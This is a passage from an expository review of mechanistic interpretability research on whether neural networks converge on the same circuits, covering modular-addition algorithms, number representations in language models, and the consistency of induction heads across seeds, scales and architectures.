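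Each number was an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input showed that the numbers form a circle. The trained network had nevertheless arranged them on circles. On a clock, each hour is a turn of 30°, so nine o'clock is at 270° and five o'clock at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or two o'clock. The network adds angles in a similar way. It represents each number $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and combines two numbers by identities such as

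$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Each possible answer $c$ then gets a score proportional to $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is right.

Here $w=2\pi k/113$, and the frequency $k$ is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. With a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, so they are barely separated. The network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

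These five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed them, accuracy fell to chance, but removing all the others slightly improved performance. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies of modular addition that found numbers arranged in circles, and calls this a robust regularity.

### Clocks and pizzas

In 2023 Zhong and colleagues named this method the "clock" and reported a different one, the "pizza". Both start with numbers on a circle. The clock adds their angles, which requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other. The pizza simply takes the point halfway between the two numbers:

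$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

where $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the positions of the two numbers. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so later layers can work out the answer from the line. But the distance from the centre depends on $a-b$. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 10 and 4, although the answers are 12 and 2. A pizza network has to rely on other frequencies for such pairs.

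Zhong and colleagues attributed the clock method to networks with ordinary, learned attention and the pizza method to networks whose attention weights were fixed and equal. They also showed that one network can run several algorithms in parallel, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes. Their results looked like a counterexample to universality because networks with the same data and nearly the same architecture seemed to use different algorithms.

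Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute this. They trained hundreds of networks, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined their inputs. Networks of both kinds had the flat disc of points produced by taking midpoints, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation. So did a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

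The disagreement may arise partly because the two groups looked at different parts of the network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the disc in the neurons' inputs, whereas Nanda and colleagues found the sum of the angles in their outputs, and a network could have both.

In another design, which received the two numbers side by side instead of adding their embeddings, the points lay on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same class of solution because a linear map can flatten the torus into the disc. By that standard, all the networks fall into one class. But it does not take into account the dependence on $a-b$, which is present in the disc and absent from the torus, and which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of the pizza algorithm.

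### From addition to shuffles

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether the method extends beyond addition. They trained networks on groups, which are sets of reversible operations where doing any two in a row is equivalent to a single operation in the set. The turns of a clock hand by whole hours form one group, and the 120 ways to reorder five objects form another. For the second group, the network receives two reorderings and has to output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

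Mathematicians can represent each operation in a group by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their operations. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with each possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices describe rotations around a circle. Most groups have several basic sets of matrices, called irreducible representations, and a network can use any combination of them, just as it can use several frequencies for modular addition. The main network trained on permutations of five objects used two sets, which explained 84.8% of the variation in its output scores.

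Networks of different designs, trained on different groups, all appeared to use this algorithm. But which matrices a network used, how many it used and the order in which they developed varied with the random seed and training settings. Chughtai and colleagues took these results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

The shared algorithm itself came into question in 2024, when Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on reorderings and described a different mechanism, based on cosets. On a clock, the hours that leave the same remainder when divided by 3, such as 2, 5, 8 and 11, form a coset. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, regard this as a refutation of Chughtai and colleagues' claim of universality. Stander's and Chughtai's teams had studied networks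 trained in the same way, so they disagreed about the explanation, not about whether the solution recurs.

### One abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue that all the reported solutions to modular addition are versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that you can identify an hour on a 12-hour clock from its remainders when divided by 3 and by 4. For example, if both remainders are 2, the hour must be 2, 5, 8 or 11 based on the first remainder, and 2, 6 or 10 based on the second, so it is 2. A network could therefore solve two small problems and combine the results.

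Networks cannot do exactly this with a modulus of 113, because 113 is prime and cannot be split into smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for one frequency. A neuron responds when the answer is in such a set, and combining several frequencies narrows down the answer.

The number of frequencies needed provably grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so squaring the modulus roughly doubles the number needed. For a modulus of 113, the proven bound implies that four randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum score.

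To test the idea, they trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers on many moduli. In the first layer, a sine wave in $a$ plus a sine wave in $b$ described most neurons well. They could replace every neuron in many of the MLPs with such waves and still get perfect accuracy. Deeper transformers also needed waves in $a+b$ after the first layer. With the composite modulus 66, all the architectures favoured frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

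The abstract algorithm leaves out which frequencies a network uses, how many neurons serve each one, and whether the network adds angles or takes midpoints. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of connections, because programmers can implement that method in several ways. Anyone examining a new network would know to look for sine waves but not which frequencies to expect. This is the grain problem from biology, in which a vaguer description makes agreement easier to find.

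Even the use of only a few frequencies depends on the network's design. MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use nearly every available frequency, about half the modulus. Adding learned embeddings or another layer reduces the number to a handful, though McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

### Number patterns in language models

The networks described so far learned nothing but arithmetic. Language models encounter numbers in ordinary text, and Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, examined whether they nevertheless develop similar representations. The tokenizer of Llama 3 has a separate token for each whole number from 0 to 999, and a model learns an embedding $e(n)$, a vector, for each. A Fourier transform measures how strongly these vectors repeat at a given frequency $\nu$. It compares them with a cosine wave and a sine wave of that frequency,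 and for $N$ numbers the resulting power is

$$P(\nu)=\frac1N\left(\Big\lVert\sum_n \cos(2\pi\nu n)\,e(n)\Big\rVert^2+\Big\lVert\sum_n \sin(2\pi\nu n)\,e(n)\Big\rVert^2\right)$$

A spike at $\nu=1/10$, or a period of 10, means that numbers with the same last digit have something in common.

Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined that had learned from text. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models without standard attention such as Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that turn words into vectors. The spikes appeared even without a network, when the researchers counted how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

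Fu and colleagues call this convergent evolution and compare it to the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods. That comparison is too strong for the spikes alone, because their pattern is already in the text. Any system that reflects how common each number is will have the spikes, whether or not it can use them.

They therefore also tested whether a linear probe, a simple classifier, could recover the remainder of $n$ after division by $T$ from the embedding. For $T=10$ the remainder is the last digit. They scored the probe by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

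$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T}$$

Kappa is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe. A kappa of 85% for the last digit means the probe is right about 87% of the time.

They trained several designs on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, with about 300 million parameters in most of them, and used two optimizers, AdamW and Muon:

| Network | Kappa for the last digit, AdamW | Kappa for the last digit, Muon |
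|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.1 | 85.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 69.7 | 77.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 80.1 | 76.7 |
| LSTM | About 0 | Not reported |

All four had the spikes. The LSTM, a design from 1997, reads a text one token at a time and updates an internal state. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 can also work this way, so this alone does not explain the LSTM's failure. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised its kappa from chance to 39 for the last digit and 85 for odd versus even. Their absence therefore explains only part of the gap.

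### Why a spike is not enough

The reason becomes clear if we group the numbers by remainder and average the embeddings in each group. Let $\mu_r$ be the average for remainder $r$, $\mu$ the average of all the embeddings, and $\Phi_T$ the total power at the frequencies $1/T, 2/T,\dots,(T-1)/T$. Fu and colleagues show that

$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N}=\frac1T\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2$$

The power measures how far apart the group averages are. If it is zero, all the groups have the same average, and logistic regression, the linear probe that Fu and colleagues used, can do no better than guessing. A spike is therefore necessary for the probe to succeed, but not sufficient, because the groups may still overlap if individual numbers lie far from their group's average.

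Fu and colleagues construct an example in which each number is a point on a line:

$$e(n)=A\,r+B\,m$$

where $r$ is the last digit and $m$ the number of complete tens, so 17 has $r=7$ and $m=1$. Let $A=5$. If $B=0.03$, all numbers that end in 2 lie between 10 and 13, all that end in 3 lie between 15 and 18, and nine cuts separate the ten groups perfectly. If $B=50$, the numbers lie in ordinary counting order, and the last digits run from 0 to 9 a hundred times. A linear probe can still make only nine cuts, so it gets at most 109 of the 1,000 numbers right. Yet $\Phi_{10}$ is the same in both cases, because it depends only on $A$.

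Something similar happened in the LSTM. It had more power at a period of 10 than the transformer did, but its embeddings varied so much within each group that the best direction for separating the groups was about 100 times less effective than in the transformer.

Fu and colleagues criticize earlier studies, including Nanda and colleagues', for inferring modular structure from spikes. This is a little unfair to Nanda and colleagues, who also removed the frequencies and measured the effect on the answers.

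### What the text contributes

To find out where usable information about the last digit comes from, Fu and colleagues changed the training of the transformer in several ways:

| Change | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible to one another | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens instead of 1,024 | 72.0 |
| No number visible to any other number | 45.0 |
| Context of two tokens | 40.6 |
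| Sequences of numbers swapped between documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random one, keeping overall frequencies | About 0 |

The spikes remained after every change, so the frequencies of the numbers are enough to produce them. The usable representation also depends on context, since both the surrounding words and the other numbers evidently help a model learn the last digit. Swapping leaves realistic sequences of numbers but breaks their connection with the surrounding words, and this harmed the representation more than hiding the numbers from one another did.

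Agreement between models also depends on the divisor. Fu and colleagues probed eight released models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, for the remainders of numbers. Results were nearly perfect in all eight for division by 2, 5 and 10. For division by 3, GPT-2 was at chance while Llama-3-8B scored 99.8. Only DeepSeek-V3 did well for division by 7, scoring 84.4. Two models can therefore both represent the last digit well when only one of them represents divisibility by 3 well.

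A probe shows only that information is available. Fu and colleagues further trained two of their transformers on addition, and the one first trained on unaltered text learned faster than the one first trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. This fits the idea that the representation is useful, but the second model's training text also lacked everything else that can be learned about numbers from normal text.

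### When addition does not settle the matter

Fu and colleagues then trained transformers on addition alone. When the numbers had up to nine digits, both optimizers produced the same spikes, and the probes for 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfect. When all the numbers and sums were below 1,000, the spikes varied with the optimizer and the seed, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, the network trained from one seed could add new pairs, while the network trained from the other never fully learned the training pairs.

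The difference comes from the tokenizer, which splits long numbers into groups of three digits. To get the last group of 417,802 + 264,351, the network has to add 802 and 351, which makes 1,153, then output 153 and carry 1. Each output token is therefore a sum modulo 1,000, with a possible carry. Sums below 1,000 never wrap around, so a task limited to them doesn't favour one modulus over another.

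A more direct comparison kept the task fixed and changed the tokenizer. On six-digit addition, a tokenizer that split numbers into groups of three digits led to the usual spikes and good probes, but one that made most numbers a single token led to neither. The tokenizer changed what the model had to compute for each output token. In these experiments, the task alone did not determine the representation.

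The base matters too. Networks that added in base 15 had good probes for 3, 5 and 15, while those that added in base 16 had none. Fu and colleagues explain this by the Chinese remainder theorem, since 15 is 3 times 5 but 16 cannot be split into smaller factors that share no divisor other than 1. That may be right, but the last digit in base 16 still determines whether a number is odd or even, so it isn't obvious why these networks had no good probe for parity.

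### Five levels of agreement

The arithmetic results separate five claims that the phrase "the same solution" can cover:

| Level | Two networks agree if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | They give the same answers | Networks described as clocks and pizzas both add correctly |
| Visible pattern | The same regularity appears in their weights or activations | The transformer and the LSTM both have spikes at 2, 5 and 10 |
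| Usable representation | A simple probe recovers the same information from both | The last digit is readable in the transformer but not in the LSTM |
| Algorithm | They carry out the same steps | Researchers dispute whether clocks and pizzas differ |
| Wiring | Corresponding components and connections carry out those steps | Networks with the same algorithm may use different frequencies |

Networks with the same wiring run the same algorithm and therefore give the same answers, but the reverse does not hold. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) points out that many circuits can implement one algorithm. The levels do not form a strict order, however. The LSTM had the visible pattern without the usable representation, and one network trained on small sums gave correct answers without a readable last digit.

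For induction heads, the usual behavioural test concerns output, while the claim that they read previous-token marks concerns the algorithm.

### Comparing algorithms without describing them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare two networks' algorithms without working out both, as researchers would normally have to do. They call two networks interpretively equivalent if the networks share a high-level algorithm, and they count two algorithms as the same if every network that implements one also implements the other.

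Their test begins by making variants of each network that should still use its original algorithm, for example by altering components that do not affect the behaviour. It then compares internal representations to see whether a network is closer to its own variant or to the other network. If $p$ is the share of comparisons in which its own variant is at least as close, the score, called congruity, is

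$$\text{congruity}=1-|2p-1|$$

If the two networks use the same algorithm, the variant should be closer about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose methods they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six methods, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same method and lower when the methods differed more, averaging 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

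They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier studies had found the same circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one across the Pythia models. Congruity scores fit this pattern, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although a couple of pairs from different families were more alike than expected. All these models are transformers trained on text, but the circuit for this task seems to recur only within a family.

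The language-model test depended on those earlier studies, because Sun and Toneva made the variants by altering components outside the known circuits. Researchers using the method on an unexamined model must first find which components matter. This is a milder form of Steel's circle, since it requires locating the circuit but not explaining it.

### Several explanations of one network

All these comparisons assume that each network has one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

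Researchers tested parts of a neural network one at a time by deleting everything else and checking whether the part still computed XOR. They found 85 different circuits that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activity. Each circuit allowed 535.8 complete interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 across all 85 circuits.

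Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not single out one explanation. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues tested whether the intermediate steps of each version corresponded to groups of neurons. A version passed only if changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. Both versions passed perfectly in the same network, and together they could be matched to its neurons in 159 ways.

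As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logical operations at once reduced the number, up to about four operations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

These are toy networks, and large language models may be different. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They suggest that having several explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. It matters more to someone asking whether two networks share a circuit, because they have to compare the networks' explanations.

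If two researchers studied identical copies of the XOR network and each reported one of the 85 circuits at random, they would report the same circuit about 1% of the time. Real searches are not random, but different methods can favour different circuits, so two teams may describe different mechanisms even when their networks are alike. This may partly explain the disagreement between Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues.

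Researchers can also see the same algorithm in different networks because they expect to find it. A researcher who expects "A or B, but not both" will find it in the XOR network, and one who expects a different version will find that instead. If each finds the expected algorithm in ten more networks, both will report that it recurs, although their explanations conflict. To guard against this, researchers can run the same search on networks known to work differently. If the search finds the expected circuit there too, finding it elsewhere is only weak evidence that those networks use it.

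Another useful test is one for which rival explanations predict different results. For induction, researchers could erase the previous-token marks while leaving the information about positions intact. Copying should then fail in a network that relies on the marks, but continue in one that uses the position-based algorithm.

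## What each warrant predicts for an unexamined model

A warrant is what justifies an inference from examined cases to unexamined ones. For circuits, the candidate warrants are weight inheritance, shared design, task demand and optimization pressure. Any of them could explain why two examined networks both contain induction heads, but they lead to different predictions about a network that nobody has examined.

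### Five ways for circuits to agree

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M track noun phrases. The head numbers would mean nothing in a model retrained from another seed, but that model might still have noun-phrase heads, perhaps in the same layer. A finding like this can therefore carry over on some of Trott's five axes of correspondence and fail on others. The axes are function, development during training, position, relations to other components, and configuration in weight space.

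Trott considers function the only axis that is strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing, and knows of no research on the configuration of induction heads. The warrants predict agreement on different axes:

| Warrant | Function | Development | Position | Relations | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight inheritance | Same | Present from the start | Same layer and head number | Same | Nearly the same weights |
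| Shared design | Usually the same | Similar if the training setup is similar | Similar depth at most | Same kinds of parts | No prediction |
| Task demand | Same | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Optimization pressure | Same | Steps form in a similar order | No prediction | Those of the solution that training reaches most easily | No prediction |

Weight inheritance makes the riskiest predictions, so it gets the strongest support when they come true. Suppose two models have the same design, and each has its three strongest induction heads in the same 16-head layer. If the models were trained separately, those heads would have the same three numbers only one time in 560. A match would therefore be good evidence that one model is a modified copy of the other.

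Task demand makes the safest prediction, so we learn little about the circuit when it comes true. Optimization pressure is the easiest warrant to misuse, because whatever circuit turns up, we can say afterwards that it was the easiest one for training to reach. To make a real prediction, researchers have to name the circuit beforehand, for instance by training small models of the same design and noting which solution most of them reach.

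### When and where the heads form

Trott tested two of the axes, development and position, on heads that attend to the previous token. If $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from token $i$ to token $j$, its score on a text of $n$ tokens is

$$R_h=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,i-1)$$

Trott calculated this score at 16 points in training for nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, using sentences from ten English stories, and tracked the highest-scoring head in each model. A single curve that depended only on the training step and rose sharply at around 1,000 steps accounted for 95% of the variation across all 36 models ($R^2=0.95$). The correlation between two models' trajectories averaged 0.99 when the models were the same size and 0.95 when they were different sizes. In larger models, the score started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and ended higher.

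Every trajectory starts low and ends high, so any curve that rises at about the right time will fit fairly well, which makes the $R^2$ less surprising. The models also shared a corpus and a batch size, so their agreement in timing is not specific evidence of shared design.

The heads' positions agreed much less across seeds. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found the same pattern among heads that help with ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb", for example, such a head attends from "lamb" to "marinated", the clue that the lamb is food. The largest changes came between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in all nine seeds of Pythia-14M, but the head with the most attention to the clue was in layer 3 in roughly half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

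This is only a partial replication, since it used the same nine models. The clue also always came immediately before the ambiguous word, so an ordinary previous-token head would have scored well too. Rivière and Trott therefore tried moving the clue further away, as in "tense kind of atmosphere". The heads they had identified in the main version of Pythia-14M were only weakly robust to such changes, while several in Pythia-410M were more robust.

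A larger study trained its own models. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared 26 designs, with 50 seeds for each design of two, four or eight layers and five seeds for each with twelve. For a head $h$ in one model, they looked for the most similar head $h'$ in the same layer of each of the other $N-1$ models and averaged the results:

$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{\text{other models}}\ \max_{h'}\ \text{sim}(h,h')$$

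Here "sim" is the cosine similarity of the two heads' attention scores, averaged over 100 prompts. In an eight-layer design, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but fell to 0.70 in the fifth. Deeper designs had a larger dip in the middle layers. Replacing the optimizer Adam with AdamW, which steadily shrinks the weights, made heads in the deeper designs more alike across seeds and left performance almost unchanged.

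This result counts against predicting individual induction heads, because they often sit in the middle layers. But Bali and colleagues did not sort heads by function, so they don't show whether induction heads are among the unstable ones. Two models could also divide induction among their heads differently, and then individual heads would match poorly even though both models have the circuit.

Changing a model's design can also change which layers the heads are in. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a model whose keys and values both come from one compressed vector. It found five induction heads, all in layer 12, and previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5. The paper suggests that the shared vector forces induction heads into the same layer, but five heads in one model are too few to establish this. The previous-token heads still came before the induction heads, as the usual circuit requires,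 so in this case the order of the heads was easier to predict than their layers.

Similar timing doesn't require a shared architecture either. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared more than 1,400 checkpoints (saved states from training) of transformers and two designs without standard attention, Mamba and RWKV. In all three architectures, predictions first came to resemble the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, and then of longer sequences. This finding is about behaviour and doesn't show which components produce it. Still, if a transformer and a Mamba model begin to copy at a similar point in training, we cannot take this as evidence that they have similar parts.

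### Circuits across training and scale

Before Trott named the axes, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared whole circuits in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training, using four tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject or completing a date with a later year. At each checkpoint, an automated method scored the connections between components, and the researchers kept the smallest set that achieved at least 80% of the model's performance on a task.

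In most of the models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues' formula, which uses only batch size and sequence length, gives about 390 steps for Pythia, or 0.8 billion tokens. The formula predicts when the first signs of the heads appear, so the gap doesn't clearly show that it failed, but an error of a factor of two or more would limit its use. A prediction about order is even harder to test. In the simplified transformer that Muşat and colleagues analysed, retrieval of the previous item starts developing last. In Pythia, previous-token heads and induction heads both appear at around 2 billion tokens, too close together to tell from the published figures which comes first.

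Tigges and colleagues studied one algorithm closely, the one that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary":

1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Induction heads can do this, and so can duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token.
2. S-inhibition heads pass on which name was repeated and where.
3. Name-mover heads use this information to attend to "Mary" and copy it. Copy suppression heads lower the probability of "John".

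To test whether a model still used this algorithm, the researchers disabled the heads responsible for each step and compared the damage with the damage from disabling every component that could have contributed. These heads generally accounted for more than half of the damage, and the heads in the last step accounted for more than 70%. These shares stayed fairly stable throughout training, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

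Individual heads were less reliable. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover head after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Towards the end of training, the head that did most to continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" lost this function just as a head six layers later gained it. Weight inheritance therefore supports predictions about which head performs a function after a short fine-tuning run, but it supports them less if a developer continues training for hundreds of billions of tokens.

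These models differ even though they all belong to one family. The algorithm in Pythia-160M doesn't use duplicate-token heads, but the larger models do. Copy suppression heads help Pythia find the right name, but they made the answer worse in GPT-2, where an earlier team first described this circuit. Similarly, the CRY proteins of flies and mice are related but have different roles. Tigges and colleagues also warn that models may solve harder tasks in more varied ways.

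One objection is that none of this matters, because interpretability need only describe individual models. A regulator who wants to know whether a particular chatbot is safe has little use for a theory of all chatbots. Trott replies that researchers do look for general circuits, and that the field would be far more manageable if such circuits exist. Both points are true, but they don't show that researchers have to look for general circuits.

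Even someone who cares about a single model needs to know which findings are likely to last. Developers keep training and fine-tuning the models they deploy, so a description of one model soon becomes a prediction about its next version. One head in Pythia-160M changed its function during training, so a researcher who described it at 20 billion tokens would have been wrong about it at 40 billion, though right about the algorithm.

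### Choosing a reference class

Trott also asks which population a studied model represents. A fine-tuned copy of Pythia-410M is a descendant of that model, a member of the Pythia family, a transformer trained on English text and a neural network. A circuit may be common in some of these classes and rare in others. Philosophers call the question of which class to use the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

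This advice is hard to follow for circuits. Researchers have examined few members of most narrow classes and have sampled the wider classes badly. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the vast majority of mechanistic research has concerned just three families: convolutional image models, BERT-based text models and GPT-based text models. Whether the findings hold for other families is still unknown.

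An old formula of Laplace's shows what difference the class makes. If $k$ out of $n$ examined members have a circuit, and we began by considering every possible frequency equally likely, the probability that the next member has it is

$$P(\text{next has it})=\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

If all nine seeds of one design have induction heads, the probability that a tenth seed will have them is 10/11, or 91%. But if seeds of the same design always agree, the nine count as a single observation about designs, and the probability for a new design is only 2/3, or 67%. Training another 90 seeds would raise the probability for a new seed to 99% but leave the probability for a new design unchanged. Finding the heads in three more independent designs would raise the latter to 5/6, or 83%.

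The warrant determines which models a claim covers. Weight inheritance covers copies of a model in which the circuit had already formed. Shared design covers models with the same relevant parts and a similar training setup, and task demand covers every network whose training data reward the function. The same model can therefore belong with transformers for one claim and not for another. For example, transformers are a reasonable guide to whether a hybrid of attention and state-space layers can copy, but they may be a poor guide to which of its layers does what.

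### Induction in six unexamined models

The next table applies the warrants to six models. A dash means that the warrant gives no reason to expect anything in particular.

| Model | Weight inheritance | Shared design | Task demand | Optimization pressure | Confidence | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy of a studied model | Same heads, with the same numbers | Same kinds of heads | Copies repetitions | Small changes to the old circuit | High | Test the known heads on repeated random tokens |
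| New seed of a studied model | – | Same kinds of heads, similar timing, different numbers | Copies repetitions | Usual two-step circuit | High for the circuit, low for the exact layer | Test every head, then switch off the best |
| Much larger sibling | – | Same kinds of heads, but more of them | Copies repetitions | Usual circuit, perhaps with other routes | High that the heads exist, moderate that they do most of the copying | Measure how much copying survives without them |
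| Hybrid of attention and state-space layers | – | Induction heads in the attention layers | Copies repetitions | Each step forms in whichever layers learn it most easily | High for the copying, moderate for attention's role, low for the source of the marks | Switch off the attention layers, then the others' contribution |
| DNA model | – | Induction heads if it has attention | Copies repeated segments if they are common enough | Matches on several letters | Moderate for the copying, low for the circuit | Repeat a random DNA sequence and compare the errors on the two copies |
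| Closed commercial model of undisclosed design | Unknown | Induction heads if it is a transformer | Copies repetitions | Usual circuit if it is a transformer | Very high for the copying, moderate for the circuit | Have it continue a repeated random sequence |

The prediction for a fine-tuned copy is specific and can be checked in minutes. Prakash and colleagues' results on entity tracking justify high confidence in it, though they concern a different circuit. It could fail if the fine-tuning was very long or used data that penalized repetition.

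For a new seed or a larger sibling, researchers have to test every head and then switch off the ones that pass. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) did this in models with about a billion parameters and compared the damage with the effect of switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers. In OLMo 1B, switching off each of nine random selections made almost no difference, but in Pythia 1B the effect depended heavily on which heads were selected. When the effect of switching off random heads is large or unexpected, the paper recommends trying at least five random selections.

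We should be less confident about the larger sibling because size may add other routes to the same output. Barez and colleagues say that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, but its core principle stays the same. Tigges and colleagues also found that circuits have more components in larger models. Other routes may be why the largest model in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context* still scored above chance without its induction heads.

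DNA has only four letters, and this changes what an induction head has to match. Suppose that the letters are random and equally common, and that the context contains 1,000 of them. A stretch of $k$ letters will then match about

$$\frac{1000}{4^k}$$

places by chance. A single letter matches about 250 places, five letters match one, and eight letters match 0.015. With a vocabulary of 50,000 random tokens, a single token matches only 0.02 places. A DNA model that reads one letter at a time should therefore need marks that cover about five to eight earlier letters, where a language model can often manage with one. If someone found a DNA model that copied reliably with marks from just one letter back, this prediction would be wrong. The protein models that Pomerants and colleagues examined also drew on several neighbouring positions, which is mildly encouraging.

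Outsiders can test only one prediction about the closed model, and hardly anyone would doubt it. Longer random sequences might hint at the design, because a model with a fixed-size memory must eventually fail on them. However, ordinary transformers can also get worse with distance, so a failure would not prove that the model lacks attention. The company may have started from an earlier model's weights, in which case weight inheritance applies, but only people with access to both sets of weights could check the heads.

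### Tracing the circuit in a hybrid

For the hybrid, Steel's comparative process tracing can narrow the question down to the stages where hybrids are most likely to differ from transformers.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) divides retrieval into writing and reading. In the writing stage, the model applies the same local rule at every position, such as marking each token with its predecessor. In the reading stage, it searches for a particular mark, and where it finds one depends on the context. Many kinds of layer can apply a local rule, including the short convolutions that mix neighbouring positions in Mamba, but searching the whole context is harder for a layer with fixed-size memory. A hybrid is therefore most likely to differ from a transformer in the writing stage.

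*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) supports this with models trained to recall which value had followed a given key. Transformers and Mamba both solved the task by induction, but Mamba did so with its short convolutions rather than its state-space component. Some other designs worked out the association only at the last position, in a single layer, without storing the pairs in advance.

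Experiments on hybrid models suggest that attention retrieves information from the context. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off attention in RecurrentGemma and Jamba, and retrieval success fell to 0%. Keeping only 15% of the attention heads left retrieval nearly perfect. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) disabled just nine heads in Zamba2-7B. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, dropped from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its accuracy on tests of factual knowledge stayed at about 70%.

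A model that cannot retrieve without attention may still need its other layers for part of retrieval, so Michalak and Abreu slightly overstate their conclusion that retrieval depends exclusively on attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) examined hybrids that use both ordinary attention and linear attention, a form that needs less compute and has a compressed memory. It found that ordinary attention retrieved the information, but linear attention helped determine what it retrieved.

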